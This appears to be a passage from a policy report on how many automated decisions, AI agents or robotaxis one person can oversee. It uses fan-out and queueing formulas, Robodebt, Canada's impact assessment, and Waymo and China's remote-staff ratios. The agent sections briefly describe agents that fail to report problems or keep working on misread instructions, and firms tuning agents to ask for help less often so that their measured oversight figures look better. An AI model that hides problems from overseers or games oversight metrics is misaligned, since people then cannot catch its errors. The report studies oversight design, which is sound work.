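Weighting by money works a little better, because a rule that cut every $100,000 claim by a quarter would cost customers $25 million. But if people settle the large claims, each of the 20 reviewers handles about 50, and a careless reviewer who underpaid all 50 by a quarter would cost customers $1.25 million. Although the small claims are only 11% of the money, a mistake by a program that settles them could cost customers more than one reviewer's mistake on the large claims. The comparison changes if all 20 reviewers follow the same mistaken manual.

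The insurer could limit how long a rule runs before a person checks its results. Checking 300 randomly chosen small claims a week, at five minutes each, would take less than 4% of the reviewers' time. Within a week, reviewers would notice a fault that affected every claim, limiting the loss to about $1 million. If the fault affected only 1% of claims, a sample of 300 would include at least one affected claim 95% of the time.

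A recent Australian case had the same pattern. Prihartono (2026), in *ASIC Watch*, reports that the credit provider Snaffle charged interest on the full purchase price instead of the unpaid balance, overcharging customers by almost A$20 million across more than 38,000 contracts, or about A$500 per contract. In May 2026 a court fined Snaffle A$33.5 million.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a wrong rule on a much larger scale. From 2015 the government used the scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments, relying heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Averaging would show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no pay, so she would appear to owe money.

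Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report republished by Self-Employed Australia. The commission thought those reviews had probably already found most of the overpayments. Automation made it cheap to pursue the cases least likely to reveal overpayments, and by Christmas 2016, according to the legal magazine LSJ, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

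*Accountability and justice*, which argued for the Royal Commission, estimates that the Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims and quotes the commission's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The inquiry also linked the scheme to at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

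Weighting decisions by the money involved would have placed the average debt below the insurer's middle tier. Weighting them by their effect on rights would have worked better, because each notice told someone that they owed the state money.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging, but the scheme continued until 2019, with officials still applying the rule to everyone else. Sampling decisions therefore helps only if the person who checks them can suspend the rule.

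In 2020 the government cancelled every debt based on averaging. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. According to TRT World, repayments and compensation total A$2.4 billion.

The tiers might not have caught Robodebt either. The EU AI Act lists software that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits as high-risk, but its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, such as income averaging. Canada's directive explicitly covers rules-based systems, so a similar scheme there would need an impact level, and the department running the scheme would do the scoring.

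### Who sets the weights, and when

Canadian departments determine a system's level with a questionnaire of 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, questions about the system's data are worth up to 55 points, questions about its impact up to 52, and the single question about the type of decision up to 8. A system reaches Level III at 51%, or roughly 86 points.

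The impact and decision questions together carry at most 60 points, or 36% of the total. A system could therefore get the worst possible score on every question about what it does to people and still be in Level II, where no person has to be involved. A system that harmful would probably score points on other questions too, but whether it rose above Level II would depend on those points.

Departments can also lower a system's risk score by 15% if they earn at least 80% of the points on 41 questions about mitigation, such as consultation, data quality and appeals. A system with 95 points would fall from 56% to 48%, and so from Level III to Level II. The deduction makes sense where an appeals process reverses mistakes, but departments can also earn it through consultations that may have changed nothing.

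The questionnaire leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever fills it in. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises it for asking seemingly subjective yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision are very high. A department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. Systems at Level II and above need outside reviewers, but the department selects them, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Departments must publish the results, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

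The people affected by an automated system may see the stakes differently from the agency that uses it, as with Canada's software for sorting visitor visa applications. The immigration department placed the software in Level II and rated its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because it automates only positive findings on eligibility and leaves every refusal to an officer. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared that assessment with applicants' discussions on Reddit. Applicants described delays and refusals that affected job offers, weddings and, in one case, whether a pregnant woman's parents could be with her for the birth. The evidence is limited, because only about 5% of some 3,200 posts concerned these visas and the posts do not show that the software caused the delays. Still, it suggests that a weight based only on refusals will miss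 the harm caused by waiting.

The Canadian government acknowledges that risks are hard to anticipate fully during development, so it requires departments to redo the assessment before launch and review it on a schedule afterwards. Better foresight might not have stopped Robodebt, however. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) lists among the issues the failure of ministers and public servants to find out that the scheme was unlawful, but also "knowledge of or reckless indifference to such unlawfulness". Officials who know that a scheme is unlawful, or do not care, can still give it a low score, so the department running a scheme should not make the final decision on its level.

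A regulator could give decisions with unknown risks a high weight at first, the reverse of Canada's rule, and lower it as evidence arrives. Successful appeals are useful evidence when losses are large, but less useful when the loss is $50. The tribunal rulings against averaging would have justified raising Robodebt's weight while the scheme was still running.

### When a weighted cap beats a raw count

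When a cap is meant to prevent costly mistakes and the stakes vary a lot, weighting decisions works better than counting them. The insurer's largest claims are 500 times its smallest, so a count treats very different decisions as equal. Where most decisions have similar stakes, weighting changes little and leads to arguments over how many points each decision should get.

Capping the share of money that software may decide is a poor way to preserve skill. If software settled everything a 50% cap allowed, each reviewer would handle about 41 claims a month, each for $100,000, and new reviewers would have no simple claims to learn from.

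The weight should also come from a fact that exists before the decision and is hard for the firm to change, such as the amount on a claim form. If the weight depends on judgement, as reversibility points do, someone with no stake in the outcome should set it and test whether a modest change would reverse that outcome. If so, the regulator should say directly which decisions people must make, as Canada does at Levels III and IV.

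Even a well-chosen weight needs a separate limit on how many decisions one rule may settle before someone with the power to stop the rule checks a sample. Without that limit, a money-weighted cap would have allowed the $4.5 million error at the insurer, while a 50% cap on the raw count would at least have kept the software from deciding 40,000 of the small claims.

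## Calculating how many machines one person can oversee

A person with the power to stop a faulty rule can watch only a limited number of machines at once. Robotics researchers call this limit fan-out and calculate it from two measurements, neglect time and interaction time.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it right. A robot that runs alone for NT minutes and then takes up IT minutes of someone's time goes through a cycle of NT + IT minutes. In one cycle the person can help (NT + IT)/IT robots in turn before the first needs help again, so

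fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If a robot can be neglected for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of interaction, one person can oversee 20 robots. If each interaction takes four minutes, the number falls to 5.75, or about six. An ordinary car needs its driver almost all the time, so its neglect time is close to zero and the formula gives one car per person.

The formula assumes that the robots are alike and independent, that no two need help at once, and that the person notices every problem immediately and never rests. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Limiting the person to that level, while keeping the other assumptions, lowers the first answer from 20 to 14 and the second from about six to four.

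### Robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea in 2004 with simulated robots. Groups of eight people, each with 18 robots, raced for cash prizes to find ten targets in a maze. The simplest robot stopped at any obstacle, a better one bounced off and tried again, and the best planned a route around the obstacles it could see. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at any moment.

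| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Everyone used the same controls, so each interaction should have taken about the same effort whichever robot they had. Olsen and Wood estimated that effort by dividing the time a robot kept moving after a command by the fan-out. The three estimates did not differ significantly in either maze, which supports the formula. The formula held less well on a smaller screen that forced people to scroll, where the estimated effort rose by about 25% for the two better robots but 46% for the simplest, whose users could barely keep more than one moving.

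These results make it hard to set a single legal ratio. The planning robot's fan-out nearly doubled when the maze had fewer obstacles, so a firm that tested its machines in easy conditions could claim almost twice the ratio. Testing without people also gave misleading results. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it got stuck, which consistently produced times that were too high. In real use, people stepped in before the robot reached a dead end, and they gave it short errands because they did not trust it with long ones.

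A person can also oversee more robots when they move slowly, because a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. People kept 4.4 of the bouncing robots moving at the lowest speed and 1.6 at a speed five times higher. Multiplying the number of robots by their speed shows that the fast ones covered almost twice as much ground in total. A firm could therefore raise its measured fan-out by slowing its machines down. If it speeds them up, a ratio that was safe when the law set it allows too many machines per person.

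Some robots move in formation, so one command directs many of them. If a person can handle four formations of 25 robots, the fan-out is four but the overseer ratio is 100 robots per person. One person can plausibly direct a large swarm this way, but a mistaken command misdirects 25 robots at once. A rule based on fan-out would have to specify whether it counts robots or formations, much as a limit on AI agents has to specify whether an orchestrator and its sub-agents count as one agent.

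### Problems that nobody notices

Cummings and Mitchell added the time a machine spends waiting for help, WT, to the formula:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

They divide WT into the time a machine spends in a queue while the person helps another machine, and the time before the person notices a problem. If problems in the first example wait two minutes on average before the person starts on them, the number of machines one person can oversee falls from 20 to 19/(1 + 2) + 1, or about seven.

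They measured these waits in a simulated air mission. Twelve people, mostly military personnel or officer cadets, each supervised four drones that had to reach and hit targets on schedule. Each person had two half-hour sessions, one in which plans had to change seven times and one in which they had to change 13 times. Three people worked with each of four versions of the software:

- a table of times and targets
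- the same information as a colour-coded timeline
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods and recommended changes
- a timeline with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds

When the measured waits were included, the number of drones that one person could in theory control fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, and queues caused much less. Even with the software that fired by itself, which left people with the least to do, the number fell by 36%.

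Unexpectedly, operators who received the recommendations spent their free time trying to perfect the schedule, failed to notice drones in trouble, and were not effectively controlling even the four they had. With only three people per version, this is weak evidence about the software. The percentages are also calculated from tests with four drones, because nobody supervised more. The experiment does show that how many drones a person can oversee depends on what the screen draws attention to, which an overseer ratio alone does not specify.

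Advice from software can also help. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators found 20% more targets when software advised them. They believed they could manage 7.5 drones with the advice and 6.8 without it. These figures are the operators' own estimates, and people who miss problems can't easily judge how many they miss.

### Calls that arrive together

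Average times don't show how often several machines will need help at once. Suppose a fleet has 100 vehicles and each needs two minutes of help every two hours. The neglect time is 118 minutes, so the fan-out formula gives 60 vehicles per person. The fleet generates 200 minutes of work every 120 minutes, which keeps 1.67 people busy on average, so two operators would seem to be enough.

But calls don't arrive at regular intervals. Agner Erlang, a Danish engineer, worked out the consequences for telephone exchanges about a century ago. If calls arrive at random, their lengths vary randomly around the average, a is the average number of busy operators and c is the number on duty, then

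chance of waiting = W/(1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + W), where W = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

With three operators, W is 1.74 and the terms before it add up to 4.06, so 1.74/5.79, or 30%, of calls have to wait.

| Operators on duty | Vehicles per person | Calls that wait | Average wait for those calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 76% | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 33 | 30% | 1.5 minutes |
| 4 | 25 | 10% | 51 seconds |
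| 5 | 20 | 3% | 36 seconds |

Two operators can just about handle the work, but three in four calls have to wait. Whether that is acceptable depends on where the vehicle has stopped, because a six-minute wait is a nuisance in a car park but could kill someone on a level crossing.

At the same ratio of vehicles to operators, calls are also more likely to wait at a small firm than at a large one. In a fleet of 100 vehicles with four operators, 10% of calls wait. At a firm with 25 vehicles and one operator, 42% wait, because no one else can answer while the operator is busy. A regulator who copied the ratio of a large, well-run fleet would permit much worse service at small ones. A limit on waiting time would hold large and small firms to the same standard.

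Erlang's formula also assumes that calls are independent, which fails when one cause stops many vehicles, such as a flood, a network fault or a bad software update. If all 100 vehicles call at once, four operators need 50 minutes to help them all, and the average vehicle waits 24 minutes for an operator. A larger fleet with the same ratio of vehicles to operators would do no better, since a thousand vehicles with 40 operators would also take 50 minutes. Clearing the calls in ten minutes would take 20 operators for the 100 vehicles, or five vehicles per person. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to decide whether it is for routine calls, which can justify 25 vehicles per person, or for a shared fault, which justifies only five. The firm could also arrange for stranded vehicles to pull over safely, which would make a long queue less dangerous.

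### Managers, subordinates and variety

Management theorists asked a similar question about people long before anyone supervised robots. They call the number of subordinates a manager can direct the span of control. V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, argued in 1933 that the work grows much faster than the number of subordinates, because a manager also has to deal with relations among them. He counted three kinds of relationship:

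- one with each subordinate alone, which gives n for n subordinates
- one for each way that a subordinate can deal with another, which gives n(n − 1)
- one for each way of dealing with a subordinate in the presence of some group of the others, which gives n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)

For n subordinates, the three kinds of relationship add up to n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1). Five subordinates give 5 + 20 + 75 = 100 relationships, six give 222, and ten give 5,210, which would make Davenport's limit of about ten agents per person look far too generous.

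Graicunas counted possible relationships, however, so his total measures workload only if every combination needs the manager's attention and takes equal effort. Ten agents that check separate insurance claims have no reason to interact, so the manager has ten relationships to look after. The fan-out formula instead assumes that the machines never affect each other. Agents that edit the same program fall between these two cases, and the number of files they share is a better guide to the manager's workload than either formula.

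Another argument uses the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller can keep a system within bounds only if it has as many different responses as the system has different disturbances. For example, a thermostat that can only heat cannot cool a room on a hot day.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) turns the law into a test for overseers of AI agents. The variety that people can handle, multiplied by the gain from their tools, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. Suppose the reviewers at the invented insurer can recognise and handle 50 kinds of problem, and its agents can produce 1,000 kinds at their peak. The tools then have to multiply the reviewers' capacity by 20, for instance by blocking some actions automatically and grouping the remaining alerts.

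This test can give a different answer from a limit on numbers. On Ashby's reasoning, one general-purpose agent that can fail in hundreds of ways is harder to oversee than a thousand copies of a program that can fail in five. That seems right for problems that need a considered response, but five kinds of problem can still overwhelm a reviewer if each occurs a thousand times a day. Counting the kinds of problem therefore cannot replace calculating the time needed to handle them.

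A larger difficulty is the lack of an agreed way to count kinds of behaviour. An insurer could count all underpayments as one kind of problem or divide them by cause, just as it could split one claim into several decisions. A firm could also inflate the gain from tools, for example by claiming a gain of 20 for a dashboard that nobody reads. Telukunta and colleagues present the inequality as something an auditor could check and prove false, but their empirical studies cover recorded failures, commercial tools and public deployments, and don't measure the capacity of overseers.

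### How many AI agents people supervise now

Studies that directly measure how many AI agents one person can oversee are recent and small. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers at their own organisation, Microsoft Research, who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight of the 14 reported running three sessions at a time, and most ran between two and four. Their personal maximums ranged from three to eight, although one described sending small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

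Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which jobs can run side by side, logs each session and shows on one screen which agents need attention. They tested it on 16 other developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each person had 20 minutes to complete six programming jobs with the tool and another 20 minutes to complete six similar jobs without it.

| Measure (averages) | Without the tool | With the tool |
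|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Jobs completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me", out of 7 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Feeling of being in control, out of 7 | 3.9 | 4.3 (no significant difference) |

The improvement in noticing could matter because unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in the drone experiment, but people rated it themselves, and their ratings don't show how long problems went unseen. People ran more agents and finished more work, but they didn't report significantly more control or more success in redirecting an agent. One of the two people who didn't prefer the tool reported being "scared of giving up control".

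The study probably overstates how many agents these developers could supervise on real work, because nobody had to review or merge any code. Experienced users with better tools and small, separate jobs might manage more. The study also counted how many agents people chose to run, but did not test whether those people would have caught a serious mistake by any of the agents.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says researchers have yet to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptable error rate. It says the answer will probably depend on the goal, the field, and how much a firm will pay for reliability. The figure of three agents per person describes some programmers in 2026, so it does not establish a safe limit for insurers or laboratories.

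### Whether the vehicle formulas carry over

The fan-out formula can still be useful for AI agents if interaction time includes everything the person does for them. For a vehicle, interaction time is mostly calls to the operator. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each and had them draw diagrams of how they supervised. Older research on autopilots and industrial robots divides supervision into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. From the developers' diagrams, Park, Arvi and colleagues identified seven stages, which include waiting, reviewing the result, fixing it by hand and updating standing instructions. Time spent at one stage also changes the work at others. For example, a careful plan can reduce later corrections.

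Suppose an agent at the insurer works on a large claim for 30 minutes and asks the reviewer one question, which takes a minute to answer. Counting only the question, the fan-out is 30/1 + 1 = 31 agents per person. But if the reviewer also spends five minutes briefing the agent and nine checking its work, the interaction time is 15 minutes and the fan-out is three. If a new model does the same work in three minutes, the fan-out falls to 1.2. As with the robots in the maze, one person can oversee fewer agents when they work faster, unless she checks less.

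Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that a coding agent writes as fast as six to nine people can read, so one person can't check even a single agent by reading everything it writes.

A stranded vehicle does nothing until someone helps it, but an agent waiting for an answer can often work on something else. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent can search old records for missing information, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also withdraw its question if it finds the answer first.

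Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance, so after a few failures it is usually better to ask. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the answer can arrive while it works.

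Wang and colleagues prove that no method that ranks each agent's question separately is always best, because the right order depends on all the questions waiting. They compared rules for when to ask using a combined penalty for delay, searching and interruptions. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a rule that estimated how each pair of tasks would delay one another had an average penalty 18% to 31% lower than three common rules. The same person with the same agents can thus have quite different capacities depending on how the software schedules questions.

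A vehicle calls for help when it is stuck, but a firm can decide how unsure an AI agent must be before it asks, so neglect time is partly the firm's choice. Wang and colleagues mention that when the restaurant-booking company OpenTable is short of staff, it can adjust the thresholds at which its AI customer-service agents refer cases to people. If a law based the permitted number of agents on how often they asked for help, the insurer could double its ratio by setting them to ask half as often. The agents would then guess more, while their measured neglect times improved.

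The model also assumes that an agent can detect when it lacks information and that both the person's answers and successful searches are correct, which may not hold in practice. An agent that has misread its instructions may keep working without asking for help, and in the fan-out formula it would be counted as a machine that needs none. To use the formula for agents, a regulator would have to count briefing and checking time, measure neglect time from work that people have inspected, and include problems that agents failed to report.

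## Ratios for robotaxis and drones

The *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), from China's Ministry of Transport, let a firm run fully autonomous taxis with nobody on board if it can assure their safety, keeps them in designated areas and has the city government's approval. The firm must then use remote safety officers, and the ratio of officers to vehicles must be "no less than 1:3", meaning at most three vehicles per officer. The ministry gives no reason for choosing three.

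Taxis that are only "conditionally" or "highly" automated must still carry a safety officer, as must buses and, in principle, trucks, so their limit is one vehicle per person. On a strict reading, the limit of three covers only taxis with a higher level of automation, which no firm yet operates, and the robotaxis on Chinese streets should all have a safety officer on board. The Chinese firm Pony.ai describes its robotaxis as Level 4, which the industry calls highly automated, yet it runs them commercially in several Chinese cities without staff on board.

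The guidelines also have limited legal force. They are a trial version, and translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had not seen a final version by October 2025. The guidelines set no penalty for exceeding the ratio, though transport departments can order a firm to correct major hazards. Local departments may set stricter requirements, but the text doesn't provide for looser ones.

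Fleets have grown quickly since then. Pony.ai had more than 1,700 robotaxis in May 2026, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), and 2,768 at the end of September, according to its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). If all 2,768 were on Chinese roads at once, a limit of three vehicles per officer would require 923 officers on duty, though this is an overestimate because some of the cars are abroad. The firm's finance chief, Wang Haojun, calls the scale of operations and the remote-assistance ratio the keys to running driverless cars, in remarks carried by Longport. Robotaxi firms therefore have a commercial reason to raise the ratio. A reader's comment under *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, an essay by the safety engineer Phil Koopman, relays a webinar remark that Chinese firms now run ten or more vehicles per supervisor. If this hearsay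 is right, practice is already far from the guidelines.

The remote worker's job has also changed. The guidelines require officers who can take control of the vehicle in critical situations, while Pony.ai's chief technology officer told investors that its remote assistants give only high-level guidance and do not control the car.

National rules seem to be moving the same way. In August 2026 China announced a mandatory safety standard for autonomous driving systems, effective 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard covers robotaxis and requires them to be as safe as human drivers, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles*. The law firm Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, which relies on a machine translation of the draft,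 reports that the draft limits what remote staff may do for Level 4 cars but has few numerical criteria, and that those apply largely to Level 3. A rule on what overseers may do can stay the same as fleets grow, but a limit of three cars per person would require about 167,000 people on duty if China has 500,000 robotaxis by 2030, the number in one estimate cited by Sidley.

### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

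Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent on duty.

That figure overstates the load because many of the cars are parked, charging or waiting. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If the cars average 15 to 20 miles an hour, 1,200 to 1,600 are moving at any moment, which is 17 to 23 per agent. The load is presumably heavier in the evening and lighter before dawn.

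The 70 agents also include the Event Response Team, which handles collisions, police and towing. If 20 of the 70 were on that team, each remaining agent would have 24 to 32 moving cars.

A car that meets something ambiguous sends a request, and whichever qualified agent is free answers it, so no agent watches a set of cars. The car can use the advice or reject it. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, described a similar arrangement in reply to an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) adds that a truck whose request goes unanswered should still be safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's reply to Markey says that an exchange typically lasts seconds and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before the agent answers. The reply also gave the 70 and the 3,000, but Waymo declined to give its operator-to-vehicle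 ratio, calling it confidential. The figure of 43 therefore comes from an outsider dividing those two numbers, and Waymo may plan its staffing around a quite different ratio.

### Six jobs behind one ratio

Robotaxi firms insist that their remote staff are assistants, not drivers. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, considers this the wrong distinction and describes six roles, each of which a person can fill on site or remotely. He gives no ratios, but each role implies a different limit on how many machines one person may oversee.

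| Role | What a remote person in this role does | What limits vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Controls the vehicle continuously | One vehicle at a time |
| Supervisor | Watches and steps in unprompted | How many vehicles one person can watch |
| Decider | Answers a specific question from the vehicle | How often vehicles ask, and how long an answer takes |
| Responder | Deals with a crash or a stuck vehicle | How long each incident lasts |
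| Standby | Waits to take on another role | The largest surge the firm plans for |
| Maintainer | Diagnoses faults | How often vehicles break down |

China's safety officers are closest to supervisors who can become operators, since they must be able to take over and the guidelines call for firms to monitor their vehicles continuously. Most of Waymo's agents are deciders. China's limit of three and Waymo's figure of 43 therefore concern different work, so comparing them doesn't show that China is too strict or Waymo too lax.

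One person can also change roles within minutes. After a Waymo car struck a student near a school in Santa Monica, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. During the incident, that agent was acting as a responder and presumably could not answer other cars.

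Tesla told Markey in a letter that its staff can, as a last resort, become operators, taking control of a car that is stationary or nearly so and driving it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but says nobody has used it outside training.

A law that sets a ratio also has to define its job titles carefully. According to DGITM (2024), the French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate, French law distinguishes an operator, who intervenes remotely, from a supervisor, who checks that operators follow procedures. Koopman's supervisor watches vehicles, so a ratio of vehicles per "supervisor" copied from one system to the other would count the wrong staff.

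### What the firms would not say

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven firms he wrote to (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to say how often their staff intervene. The firms gave him some information on how long their staff take to answer a vehicle, but the fan-out and queueing formulas also depend on how often vehicles ask for help.

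The missing request rate makes a large difference to agents' workload. Waymo's cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each agent on duty. If each ride produced one request that took 30 seconds, agents would be busy for 17 minutes an hour. With the same ratio of vehicles to people but three requests a ride, they would be busy for 51 minutes, or 85% of the time, well above the 70% at which earlier studies found that operators perform worse.

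Waymo defends withholding the number by arguing that raw request counts reveal little about how well a car drives, because cars often request help when they could safely proceed. Koopman wants more openness from the industry, but he gives a better reason for caution. He argues that if firms are under pressure to keep requests low, their cars may fail to request help when they should. A regulator could reduce that pressure by collecting the figures confidentially and using them to check staffing, without publishing a ranking of firms. Motional showed that some disclosure is possible. It told Markey that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, but it did not say how many interactions there were.

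Markey's staff had four other main findings:

- Waymo was the only firm with remote assistants overseas, in the Philippines.
- It was also the only one where a substantial share of them, about half, had no US driving licence.
- The average delay in sending information between car and person ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a maximum.
- Every firm claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, a claim that one Waymo incident puts in doubt.

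### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas. There was no crash, and the investigation is still open.

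Markey's staff ask whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain this case, and there is no sign yet that the agent was overseeing too many cars. A limit of three vehicles per person might have made no difference if the agent misread a picture, but it might have helped if the agent was hurrying. Waymo does measure its agents by handling time as well as correctness.

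The case does count against the claim that remote staff have no part in safety. Koopman argues that there is no point in asking a person a question unless the answer can change what the car does, and if it can, the person shares responsibility. He also describes an incident in San Francisco in which an agent told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, and a mishap with a crossing vehicle followed, without serious injury. Because the agent introduced the error, adding more people would help only if they gave better answers.

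Waymo's software also had trouble with school buses. Texas officials counted at least 19 earlier illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), and Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025. The Austin incident happened a month later. Six vehicles passed the bus that morning, one Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles.

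### When the machine does not call

A decider can help only if the car notices that it needs help. Koopman lists this as the first challenge for the industry, and mentions that cars from two robotaxi firms drove into wet concrete because they did not recognise it.

In the four-drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, people had to notice problems themselves and often missed them. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, also warns that communication delays or a stressed remote operator could lead to deaths. If an operator must watch for trouble, even China's limit of three may not be especially cautious, and 43 would be far too many. But a ratio from one kind of drone operation can't simply be applied to robotaxis, because the drones in that experiment needed a supervisor and most robotaxis use deciders.

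### When every car calls at once

A power cut that turns off traffic lights is a more ordinary danger for a robotaxi fleet. Koopman warns that dozens or hundreds of cars waiting for help could block roads and get in the way of emergency crews. He says firms need a way to add remote staff quickly.

If each car meets a dark signal every two minutes and needs 30 seconds of an agent's time to get past it, the fan-out formula gives 2/0.5 + 1 = 5 vehicles per person. Waymo's 70 agents could then keep at most 350 cars moving, out of the 1,200 to 1,600 normally on the road. If only one city lost power, with 250 cars on its streets, those cars would need 50 agents. The other 20 would cover every other city, at roughly 50 to 70 moving cars each. A small firm with all its cars in the affected city would have no spare agents to borrow.

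Waymo could program its cars to treat every dark traffic signal as a stop sign and proceed without requesting human confirmation. That would shorten the queue of requests but remove the human check when traffic is most confused.

*A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (2025), by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, recommends that every operations centre have a continuity plan that covers staffing and alternate sites. Waymo has four centres and moves work between them if one fails. This helps when a centre loses power, but much less when the cars all request help at once. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi firm, says it monitors how busy its staff are in real time and will call in more people or reduce the number of robotaxis available. This is in effect a limit that tightens only when the load rises, and a regulator could require it in place of a fixed ratio.

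### What a tight ratio costs

A strict ratio makes each ride more expensive, so some riders may go back to cars driven by people. If automated cars crash much less often than those cars, the rule could cause more injuries than it prevents.

The crash figures behind this argument come mostly from Waymo, which told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. If that is right, Waymo's cars would have 10 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. Suppose a stricter ratio prevented all 10 but sent 15% of the miles back to human drivers. Those drivers would have 15 crashes, five more than without the rule. The rule would do net harm if more than 10% of the miles went back to human drivers, or more than about 5% if it prevented only half of Waymo's crashes.

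Whether that many riders would leave depends on the price. With one agent for every three moving cars, Waymo would need roughly 400 to 530 agents on duty instead of 70. If it takes five employees to fill one seat around the clock and each costs $50,000 a year, the extra staff would add about $4 to $5.50 to every ride. Waymo could plausibly lose more than a tenth of its riders as a result, though some would take a bus or stay at home, which weakens the argument.

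The safety record has limits, because Waymo chose the comparison and reports injuries, as deaths are too rare to compare. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than two deaths in 127 million miles. Insurance premiums are a partial check, since insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. Pony.ai reports that insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. These premiums also suggest that robotaxis are safer, though by less than Waymo's figures do, but they reflect more than serious injuries.

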